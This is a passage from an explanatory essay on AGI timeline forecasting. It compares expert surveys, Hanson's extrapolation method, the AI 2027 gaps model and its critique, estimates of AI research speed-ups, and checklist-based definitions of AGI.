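The number of arrows leaving a milestone is also a poor measure of the time it adds. Suppose flexible memory takes one year and unlocks three capabilities that each take another year, developed in parallel. That branch of the map takes two years. If an unconnected problem takes six years, memory adds nothing to the wait, however many arrows leave it. The weaker kind of arrow means only that progress on A helps with B. Researchers may then solve B without A, though more slowly, so adding the two durations would overestimate the time.

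### When most experts think something is missing

In 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked researchers whether scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. Most respondents thought it unlikely. Someone who thinks AGI needs a new idea may still expect that idea soon, so these answers don't imply that the respondents expect a long wait.

Many researchers seem to think both that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and that it is close. A Romanian press report, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), describes an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Of the researchers, 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough,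 while 22.3% said it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years.

These percentages correspond to 54 people who thought a breakthrough was necessary and 68 who thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. If all 103 people answered both questions, at least 19 belonged to both groups. Unless they contradicted themselves by saying that AGI both existed and still needed a breakthrough, these people expected the breakthrough and AGI within five years. The poll was small, and it is unclear how well it represents the field, but it shows that people can think something fundamental is missing and still expect AGI soon.

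### Approaches and dates in one questionnaire

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked which approaches might lead to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and when it might arrive. They defined HLMI as a system that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses.

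The survey first asked which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The question was meant to get respondents to think about what HLMI would involve before they gave a date, and to show whether people who favoured certain approaches expected a longer wait. Respondents could tick any of 17 options. Nearly half chose cognitive science, about 40% chose artificial neural networks, and almost a third ticked the option for methods that were still completely unknown.

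The respondents then gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between these dates and the approaches respondents had chosen. This is surprising, since people who relied on undiscovered methods would presumably allow extra time for discovering them.

The result is weak evidence that experts ignore obstacles when they choose a date. An approach that "might contribute the most" is not necessarily indispensable, and with 170 respondents and 17 options, the analysis could have missed a modest link. Some people may also have answered the two questions without comparing their answers. About 30 ticked a box saying that no method would ever contribute to HLMI, but only seven chose "never" when asked for the year in which the probability of HLMI would reach 50%.

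Müller and Bostrom also published results from an audience poll by the organisers of AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. One question was when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of the 89 who answered, 49% expected this within 50 years. But of the 123 who answered a separate question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, only 19% expected this within 50 years.

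If both groups held similar views, many people in the audience must have thought that understanding the brain would not be enough. Pairs of dates like these can show that an expert expects further obstacles after the named one. They do not measure how much time the named obstacle adds, because nobody asked when the machines would arrive if researchers understood the brain today.

### How wording moves the date

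AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the largest series of surveys on when AGI will arrive. It has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals since 2016, varying both the event it asks about and the form of the question.

AI Impacts asks about two events. The first is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it defines as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is "full automation of labor", which arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

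The survey also asks about timing in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents are given a probability and name a year, such as the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years framing, they are given a year and estimate the probability. Someone who answers 2045 for a 50% chance should also answer 50% when asked about 2045. With enough questions, both framings should produce the same curve of probability over time.

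*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the framing of a question can move estimates of when AGI will arrive by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of AGI stays the same. The paper, a review for the research organisation RAND, is a secondary source, and language models largely drafted it under human direction and checking. One plausible explanation for the shift is that many respondents have no settled forecast in mind and build an answer around whichever number the question supplies.

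Framing also affects estimates of how much time an obstacle adds, because the added time is the difference between the expected date of AGI with the obstacle and the date without it. If an interviewer asks for the two dates in different framings, the change in wording alone could produce a difference of ten years. Using the same framing for both questions should cancel out at least part of the distortion.

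The choice between tasks and occupations has a much larger effect.

| Survey taken in | 50% date for all tasks | 50% date for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The order is the reverse of what the definitions imply. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. The probability of full automation by a given year should therefore be at least as high as that of HLMI. The two groups' answers are inconsistent, though individuals may not have contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts put the two questions to different participants.

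Sarma and colleagues attributed the later date for occupations to economic deployment, which they thought full automation required. AI Impacts' definition requires only that such machines could be built, not that anyone uses them, but respondents may still have been thinking about deployment. They may also have pictured the hardest occupation to automate when asked about occupations, and more typical work when asked about tasks. Laboratory experiments on unpacking, in which people judge named parts instead of a whole, are relevant to this second explanation. Whatever the cause, 56 years is longer than many experts expect AGI to take.

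### The newest results from conference authors

The figures for 2024 come from the fourth round of the series, which AI Impacts conducted that December and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, describes the survey's methods and main results. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at any of six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

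In the 2016 round, the 50% date for HLMI was 2061, 45 years away. In the 2024 round, it was 2042, 18 years away. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when the date became about 13 years earlier. It became another five years earlier between 2023 and 2024.

Well-calibrated forecasters revise their dates when they learn something, but they should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Three revisions in the same direction suggest that respondents had given too little weight to fast progress, although three is a small number. Some of the shift may instead reflect who was asked, since the 2016 sample came from two conferences and the 2024 sample from six venues. The dates also do not show which obstacles respondents had stopped worrying about.

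Reporting a single year also hides how unsure the respondents were. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations into one distribution and reporting two points from it instead of a median. Using the survey results available at the time, this gave a 20% chance of full automation being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This 55-year range takes into account the disagreement between answers to the two questions, but does not explain why they differ.

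### A panel that forecasts its own agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. FRI also surveys members of the public and about 60 superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments on geopolitical events.

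The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. Its demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

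The median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Assuming this happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' dates apply only if the panel agrees before 2100, so we have to multiply each chance by 0.8. This gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches one half in the late 2050s, rather than in 2050, as a reader could easily assume from the experts' answer. The calculation is approximate because it combines medians that may come from different people.

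The Forecasting Research Institute's question is also about what the panel will believe. The forecast can therefore be settled without an agreed test for AGI, but it may include a delay between AGI's arrival and the panel's recognition of it. Such questions are easy to misreport. The comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* include thanks for revising its report and post after a reader found an error involving this kind of wording.

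FRI also asked the panel what would enable or block AGI by 2040, which brings its survey closer than most to an obstacle-based forecast. But it did not ask what date each expert would give if a blocking factor they named were removed. If an expert names energy supply as a blocking factor and gives 2050 as a date, we don't know whether abundant energy would move that date to 2049 or to 2035.

### Extrapolating from the past twenty years

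Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has suggested asking AI researchers what fraction of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield has covered in the last twenty years. The forecaster then extrapolates from their answers. Researchers have watched this progress themselves, so the question draws on their experience more directly than asking for a date would. They also don't need to name or count the remaining obstacles.

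Suppose a researcher says that her subfield covered 10% of the distance in twenty years. If she measures the distance from where the field stood at the start of that period, 90% remains. At the same pace, the rest will take nine times as long, or 180 years. For any fraction f, the remaining time is

20 × (1 − f) ÷ f years.

The most serious objection is that the pace may change. Suppose it has doubled every ten years for the past twenty and continues to do so. A subfield that did one unit of work in the first decade did two in the second, for a total of three. If those three units were 20% of the distance, twelve remain. The subfield will do four in the next decade and eight in the one after, so it will finish in twenty years instead of the eighty implied by its average pace so far.

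| Share covered in the past 20 years | Time left at a constant pace | Time left if the pace doubles every 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 380 years | 39 years |
| 10% | 180 years | 30 years |
| 20% | 80 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 8 years |

The forecaster therefore needs to ask how the pace changed over those twenty years and whether the change will continue. Some experts believe that AI will speed up AI research itself, perhaps enough to cause an explosion of capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a whole round of the institute's panel designed around this possibility. If these experts are right, even the forecasts in the right-hand column may be too slow. If the easiest progress came first, even the constant-pace forecasts in the middle column may be too fast, because the last tenth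 of the distance could take longer than the first nine tenths.

Small differences between the answers can also change the forecast greatly. Few people could reliably tell whether a field has come 5% or 10% of the way to AGI, yet at a constant pace the choice changes the forecast by 200 years. The method of averaging matters too. If one researcher says 5% and another says 20%, averaging the fractions gives 12.5%, which implies 140 years, while averaging their separate forecasts of 380 and 80 years gives 230.

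Subfields create a similar problem. Suppose AGI needs both vision and planning, and that in 20 years vision has covered 50% of its distance and planning 5%. At a constant pace, vision will be ready in another 20 years and planning in another 380. AGI would have to wait for planning, but averaging the two fractions gives a forecast of only 53 years. On the other hand, planning researchers may know only their own methods, and a general method from elsewhere could solve their problem long before they do. Their subfield's past pace is little evidence of when that might happen.

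Hanson's question produces a time estimate, unlike the lists and maps, and a sceptic can see exactly which assumptions lead to it. But it combines all obstacles in a subfield into one remaining distance, so it cannot show how much time any one of them adds.

### Who answers

Who replies to a survey can affect its result as much as the wording does. Müller and Bostrom invited four groups, and response rates ranged from 65% among participants at two conferences on AGI and its impacts to 10% among members of a Greek association of AI researchers. The conference participants supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and their median 50% date was 2040, the same as the overall median. The medians for the other three groups were between 2048 and 2050. With equal response rates or a different mix of invitations, the overall median, which is the survey's best-known figure, might have been several years later.

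Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI was unlikely or a confused idea would refuse to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and prominent critic of AI, did refuse, calling the questionnaire "a waste of time". To check for this bias, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups and pressed them by email to answer. Only three did. Two expected HLMI earlier than both the mean and the median of their group, while the third expected it later than the median but earlier than the mean. These answers give no sign that non-respondents were more sceptical, but three people are too few to rule it out.

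Nonresponse could also have biased the AI Impacts survey, in which nine out of ten people did not reply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers answered the 2023 round and that most groups responded at similar rates. This makes some kinds of bias less likely, but people with strong views about AGI could still have been keener to answer within every group.

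Conference authors also differ from the people who build the most capable systems. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thought its 2024 sample probably contained too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the six venues. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of these companies expect AGI within one to four years. If their staff hold similar views, the survey's dates may be later than AI researchers as a whole would give. Company researchers may know about unpublished progress, but they also have commercial reasons for optimism, so surveying more of them would not necessarily improve the forecast.

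The groups are harder to compare because their definitions of AGI differ. A system that matched a typical person in most professions would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition, but could fall far short of FRI's standard, a 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation. The later median from FRI's panel therefore doesn't show that its members are more sceptical about progress. Sarma and colleagues observe that even with a shared definition and the same information, people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions.

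Knowing how AI works is also a different skill from judging how long something will take. In FRI's panel, researchers and superforecasters answer the same questions, and their median forecasts for AGI are only three years apart. This agreement doesn't show that either group is accurate, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no settled AGI forecasts against which to check anyone's calibration.

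Short-term forecasts can be checked sooner. In the spring of 2026, FRI asked for the length of the longest software task that an AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation organisation METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median and within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

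FRI also asked when a system would manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate. The median year was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The outcome will help show which group best judges the pace of AI over a few years, but a good record on software tasks would not prove that the same people can predict when a research problem will be solved.

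## Forecasts that put a time on each gap

A few forecasters have gone further than the surveys by listing what is missing and estimating how long it will take. The most detailed example accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released in April 2025. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) named seven gaps and estimated how many months each would take to close. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch gave their own estimates for the same gaps.

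The target was a superhuman coder, which is much narrower than AGI. Lifland and Jurkovic defined it as a system that does the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. The definition leaves out all work other than coding, including deciding which experiments are worth running. They expected such a system to speed up AI research sharply, and a separate forecast covered what would happen next. Any obstacle between a superhuman coder and AGI therefore adds time that the seven gaps don't include.

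### A ladder of milestones

The forecast starts from the point when AI systems master RE-Bench, METR's set of automatically scored research engineering tasks. A score of 1 matches METR's reference solutions. The median person scored 0.66 in eight hours, and the best AI system in early 2025 scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic set mastery at 1.5 because they thought the best human could average about that in eight hours.

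A curve fitted to past record scores reached a score of 1.5 in 2026. The forecasters then used their judgement to set 80% intervals, with a 10% chance that the true date falls before the range and a 10% chance that it falls after. Jurkovic's interval ran from August 2025 to November 2026, while Lifland and FutureSearch used September 2025 to January 2031.

A system that masters RE-Bench can solve small, clearly specified problems when a program scores its attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic divided the remaining distance to a superhuman coder into milestones, each of which adds a requirement to the one before. Systems must therefore reach the milestones in order, so a forecaster can add up the times between them. The table gives each forecaster's median and 80% interval, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

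| Gap | New requirement | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Software projects that take a person about a month, with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | Files totalling more than 500,000 lines of code, up from 20,000 | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | The same work from a vague description and without tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
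| Parallel projects | Several projects whose code interacts | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialisation | The exact projects that AGI companies pursue | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Other gaps | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
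| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

This is close to asking how much time each gap adds when the gaps are taken in a fixed order, because each figure covers only the work left after systems reach the previous milestone. Lifland, for instance, thought that by the time AI could manage very large coding projects, it would already be 50% to 90% of the way to working without feedback. But the figures are not quite added times, because they depend on progress developers make while still crossing the earlier gaps.

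FutureSearch's medians for these gaps sum to 32 months more than Lifland's, and feedback loops account for 12 of those months. Its forecasters thought a system working without tests would need memory and an understanding of what dozens of people wanted, even as their goals changed. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, they said they liked forecasting the categories independently and adding them up. But they warned that METR's tasks compare AI with competent people, not with the best engineers at a leading company, so the trend in those tasks could overstate progress.

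### How the forecasters arrived at the months

The time horizon gap has the most data because METR tracks the length of task, in human working time, that AI systems can complete. At the midpoints of Lifland's ranges, the horizon for 80% success has to grow from about 2.7 hours to 89 hours. Those five doublings would take 15 months at three months each. Simulating the uncertainty in every input gives a median of 18 months.

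The estimates for the other gaps rely much more on guesswork. For feedback loops, Lifland first guessed that taking away automatic scores and repeated attempts would set AI back by 1 to 18 months. He thought this change covered only 5% to 50% of the distance to truly hard-to-judge work, so he multiplied by 2 to 10, although 5% would imply multiplying by 20. He then took 10% to 50% of the result, because earlier milestones would have covered the rest. The language model o3-mini combined these ranges into 0.8 to 45 months, and Lifland accepted the answer because it seemed roughly right.

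Jurkovic's reasoning about the same gap leads to between 6 and 12 months, but his median is 3. He lowered the bottom of his range to 0.5 months because skills learned on easily checked tasks might transfer to other work. The model treats each directly estimated gap as lognormal, so the median is the geometric mean of the range's two ends, √(0.5 × 18) = 3 months. An expert who lowers the bottom of a range to allow for a lucky outcome therefore also lowers the median, perhaps unintentionally.

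The last gap is an allowance for hidden obstacles, which few forecasts of this kind include. It makes up 13% of Lifland's summed medians, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. Neither Lifland nor Jurkovic explained its size, and the explanation printed for FutureSearch repeats the one for feedback loops word for word. To size the allowance, the forecasters could have checked how many gaps earlier lists had missed.

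### Turning the months into a date

The sums of medians in the table are only a rough guide to the total because the ranges are so wide. The medians of Lifland's six directly estimated gaps sum to about 24.5 months, but the means sum to 68. The feedback loops gap has a median of 6 months and a mean of nearly 21. Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation set the correlation between gaps at 0.7, which keeps the median of the total close to the sum of the medians but makes very long totals more likely.

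The result is in effort time, which the simulation then converts to calendar time as AI speeds up research. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would speed up algorithmic progress (progress from better methods) by a factor of 8.5, and Jurkovic's was 5.5. They attributed half of AI progress in 2024 to better methods and half to growth in computing power, which AI would not speed up in the same way. A multiplier of 8.5 therefore makes overall progress (8.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 4.75 times as fast.

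AI provides only part of this speed-up before the superhuman coder arrives. If the multiplier rises from 1.1 to 8.5, as the authors intended, Lifland's 42.5 months of progress take about 28 calendar months. The full simulation also slows the growth of computing power and the research workforce if no superhuman coder has appeared by the end of the decade. It then subtracts a few weeks or months because companies have better systems internally than they have released.

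| Forecaster | Median from the gaps model | 80% interval | Median after considering other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2028 | 2025 to after 2050 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2025 to 2044 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | 2032 | 2026 to after 2050 | 2033 |

These dates assume no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or major supply disruption. In May 2025, Lifland revised the model, and his median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest single change, eight months, came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, and none of the seven gaps had become harder.

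### What the critics found

The most thorough criticism came in June 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by titotal (2025), a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. Titotal read the code as well as the write-up and pointed out that the simulation used the forecasters' own intervals instead of the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. The curve also depended on a ceiling of about 2.0 that Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen. When titotal fitted the ceiling too, it came out near the scores AI had already reached, which would mean that no system ever gets to 1.5.

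Lifland replied that a ceiling of about 0.5 made no sense when the reference solutions scored 1.0. He was right, but that doesn't justify including RE-Bench in the model. He agreed that it perhaps should not have been there, since it was partly left over from a version that predated METR's work on time horizons.

titotal's critique of the gaps themselves is milder. Its main objection is that they are guesses about a technology that does not exist yet, so nobody can check them. One guess also contradicts the rest of the model. Lifland based the engineering complexity gap on a doubling time of three months. But in simulations where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, titotal counted eight doublings, which would already have cut the doubling time to 1.2 months. The model's medians suggest five doublings, which gives about 1.8 months and still contradicts Lifland's figure. Correcting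 the contradiction would bring the superhuman coder slightly closer.

A programming error in the research speed-up mattered more. A multiplier that started at 1.1 and ended at 8.5 should have been 1.87 halfway to the superhuman coder, but the code produced 3.06. In the example with 42.5 months of progress, the faulty version takes about 22 calendar months instead of 28. It also implied that AI progress was already 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic thought AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. Running the model backwards in time exposed the error, and forecasters can run the same check on any model that assumes acceleration.

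The authors paid titotal $500 for the corrections. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they estimated that fixing the error delayed the median by nine months. Lifland later found a mistake in his estimate of the cost and speed gap. His median had been 6.9 months, but better reasoning would have given about 9 months from one set of data and 22 from another.

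The two sides still disagree about how useful a model like this is. titotal thought people should not base life decisions on a model that had neither strong theory nor a good fit to past data, and advised making plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project answered that people have to make such decisions anyway. Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school is betting on when AGI will arrive, even if they refuse to name a probability, and the group considered a flawed model combined with intuition better than intuition alone. This is a reasonable argument for writing the gaps down but a weaker one for the resulting date, because adding up seven guesses is not necessarily more accurate than guessing the total once.

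Another objection applies to any list of obstacles. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the complaint that people are bad at judging which capabilities a task requires, so they discover more gaps once AI has crossed the ones they listed. A reply in the same discussion argued that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work, but conceded that people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. If the objection is correct, the allowance for other gaps should be among the largest numbers in the table, but for Lifland and Jurkovic it is smaller than the allowance for cost and speed.

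The authors later said they initially placed AGI in 2027 because of one author's median estimate, which drew on several arguments and a crude early version of the gaps model. They finished the model later. It can still show whether 2027 was plausible under stated assumptions, but it is not independent evidence for that year.

### Later models drop the list

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both of its earlier models with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model forecasts when AI will reach the automated coder milestone, the point at which an AGI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute, a combined measure of computing power and better methods, this milestone requires. It does not estimate a series of gaps separately.

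Lifland had previously given more weight to the gaps model because he thought it useful to represent the gaps explicitly instead of requiring a longer time horizon to make up for them. In replying to titotal, however, the group accepted that it had combined the benchmark, the time horizon and the gaps badly. A single trend avoids having to combine them and is easier to compare with new data. But the required horizon now has to account for everything METR's tasks leave out, including vague instructions and missing feedback, so readers can no longer see how much time the forecaster allows for each.

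A single trend can also depend heavily on one assumption, which in the December model is how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. When a user set every doubling to be equally hard, the automated coder did not arrive until 2042 in the model.

The group's forecasts have since moved earlier. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a median forecast of late 2029 for the automated coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved this to mid 2028, and Lifland's median moved by a similar amount. The group shortened its timelines slightly again in an update that August. Its forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, so they exclude deliberate pauses.

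*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) combines three ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, with each author choosing how to weight them. It also compares the original scenario with events so far and finds that they have moved at about 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If this slower pace continued, the real one would arrive between mid 2027 and early 2028. But much of the scenario's progress comes from AI speeding up research in its later months, so being nearly on schedule early on is weak evidence that the rest will happen on time.

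Lifland and Kokotajlo disagree even though they share a model. In an explanation from the AI Futures Project, Lifland attributed the biggest difference between their overall views to intuition. He wrote that Kokotajlo feels that extrapolating progress in coding agents leads to an automated coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while he himself feels it will take longer.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

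The dates depend at least as much on research speed-ups as on the gaps. In titotal's comparison, removing the speed-ups from Lifland's original gaps model made the median date for a superhuman coder four years later. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier models did, and the AI Futures Project attributed much of the difference to expecting smaller speed-ups before full automation.

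AI can make individual researchers much more productive while speeding up the field only slightly. Lifland and Jurkovic considered a future in which AI raises many researchers' productivity by 50%. They thought limits on computing power might hold the gain in algorithmic progress to 15%. Since algorithmic progress accounts for only half of all progress, the overall pace would rise by 7.5%.

Estimates of the actual speed-up are mostly judgements by people close to the forecasts. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* combines six people's estimates of how much successive models had sped up algorithmic progress. The combined estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, was 9%. On the half-and-half assumption, this makes overall AI progress about 4.5% faster and shortens Lifland's 42.5 months by less than two months. His much earlier date therefore depends almost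 entirely on speed-ups that had not happened yet.

By 2026, the AI Futures Project had revised its estimates of past speed-up. In a reply under one of its posts, it put the speed-up in late 2025 at about the level it had once estimated for early 2025. It reported significant progress during the year but was very uncertain about the absolute level. Forecasters will find it hard to tell whether the predicted acceleration is on track if they cannot agree on how much AI is helping today.

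Records of software work offer firmer data on a narrower question. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 code changes merged into OpenAI's Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. It focused on 41 official collaborators and excluded automated accounts and code written elsewhere. Such data can help estimate how much work engineers complete with AI, but they cannot show whether the company chose better experiments or discovered better training methods, which is what the multiplier is about.

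The kind of work AI does well also matters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will complete some software tasks that would take people years or decades, with 50% reliability. The forecast covers only tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it puts the horizon at hours or days. If this pattern holds, AI could pass the time horizon milestone on easily checked projects while the feedback gap remained large, and long time horizons would be weak evidence of how much research had sped up.

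### Ten abilities and one breakthrough

A second group, Dan Hendrycks and more than thirty co-authors, tried to measure the distance to AGI itself in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They defined AGI as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an adult with a good education. Drawing on a theory of human intelligence, they divided cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including knowledge, reasoning and several kinds of memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

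The missing points became a list of obstacles in Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. Adam Khoja was a co-author of the definition, and Hendrycks helped with the article. They sorted the advances that AGI might need into three sizes:

- business as usual, meaning incremental research and engineering
- a standard breakthrough, on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024
- a paradigm shift, on the scale of pretrained transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern language models

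They then went through the seven abilities in which GPT-4 and GPT-5 lost many points.

| Ability | Evidence in October 2025 | Size of advance |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning test, compared with 88.9% for people. The best models barely beat chance at judging whether a video was physically plausible. | Business as usual |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Models solved visual puzzles much better from text descriptions than from images, which suggests that perception was the problem. | Business as usual |
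| Auditory processing | A start-up's voice models outperformed those of the leading AI companies. | Business as usual |
| Speed | GPT-5 was faster than people at reading, writing and mathematics, but slower at some tasks with images, sound or computer use. | Business as usual |
| Working memory | Text was at human level or above. On a test of spatial memory, GPT-5 scored 59.7%, up from 38.8% for GPT-4o. | Business as usual |
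| Memory retrieval | GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of questions in one test. Anthropic's models did so far less often. | Business as usual |
| Memory storage | Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero, because they could not keep learning after training. | Standard breakthrough |

Only memory storage, or continual learning, seemed to need a breakthrough. Khoja and Hiscott called it the gap with the most uncertain timeline, but noted that leading companies were now working on it. They quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought ideas close to existing ones might solve it. They suspected that large companies had given the sound gap low priority. If so, most of the delay there is in starting the work.

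Khoja then gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The article contains no calculation linking the three sizes of advance to these years. It also gives no estimate of how long a standard breakthrough usually takes, or how long business as usual needs to close each of the other gaps.

Some of its figures could have supported such a calculation. On the spatial reasoning test, scores rose by 27 points in the 15 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5, leaving 18 points to the human average. At the same rate, AI would close that gap in about ten more months. The overall score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a straight line through the two reaches 95% around September 2028. This is close to Khoja's median, but the continual learning score stayed at zero throughout, so the whole rise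 came from other abilities, which together count for only 90% of the total.

If AGI needed only an idea that might come at any time, Khoja's 50% chance by the end of 2028 would mean about a 68% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja's 80% implies a more predictable process, closer to steady engineering, although the article calls continual learning its most uncertain item.

Sorting the gaps by size is also open to dispute. Khoja and Hiscott acknowledge that Yann LeCun and others think world modelling may need more fundamental advances. They reply that general progress tends to raise many abilities together, so ordinary engineering might bring large gains. They may be right, but their own evidence on world modelling was the video test, on which the best models barely beat chance. If world modelling needs a paradigm shift, the forecast should move by years, and the article gives no way to work out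 how many.

A system could also meet the checklist's threshold while research obstacles remain. With ten equally weighted abilities, it could score above 95% with little more than half marks for continual learning if it did everything else perfectly. Yet Khoja and Hiscott describe the system as arguably only as strong as its weakest link. Test scores may also be a poor measure of the underlying abilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* observes that someone can expect fast gains on benchmarks and still expect a long wait for human-level AI, because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it. The objection that new gaps appear once AI has crossed the old ones also applies here, and this forecast makes no allowance for anything the list missed.

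### Karpathy's decade

Khoja and Hiscott were responding in part to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had said a few days earlier that AGI was about a decade away. Karpathy thought the remaining problems were tractable but hard, and that solving them all would take about that long. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him what would take a decade and what the bottlenecks were, he replied, "Actually making it work," in an exchange reproduced by Longterm Wiki.

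This answer points to work that a list of missing abilities tends to leave out. A lab might demonstrate continual learning in one paper, then spend years making it reliable and cheap enough to use. Lifland and Jurkovic included some of this work by requiring 80% reliability and counting cost and speed as a gap. Khoja and Hiscott judged what it would take to reach a test score, so they could expect a much shorter wait than Karpathy even if they agreed with him that every problem is solvable.

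Karpathy did not say how much of his ten-year forecast each problem accounts for, so nobody can tell how much time continual learning would add or what kind of progress should shorten the forecast. Khoja and Hiscott also conceded that their definition of AGI might not match what Karpathy meant by the term.

Even if Karpathy and Khoja defined AGI the same way, Karpathy's "a decade" would be hard to compare with Khoja's probabilities because it is a single number. If it is a median, and the yearly chance of AGI stays constant until it arrives, it implies about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, compared with Khoja's 50%. If he meant that AGI would almost certainly take between eight and twelve years, the chance by then would be close to zero.

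## Models built on discovery rates and chains of probabilities

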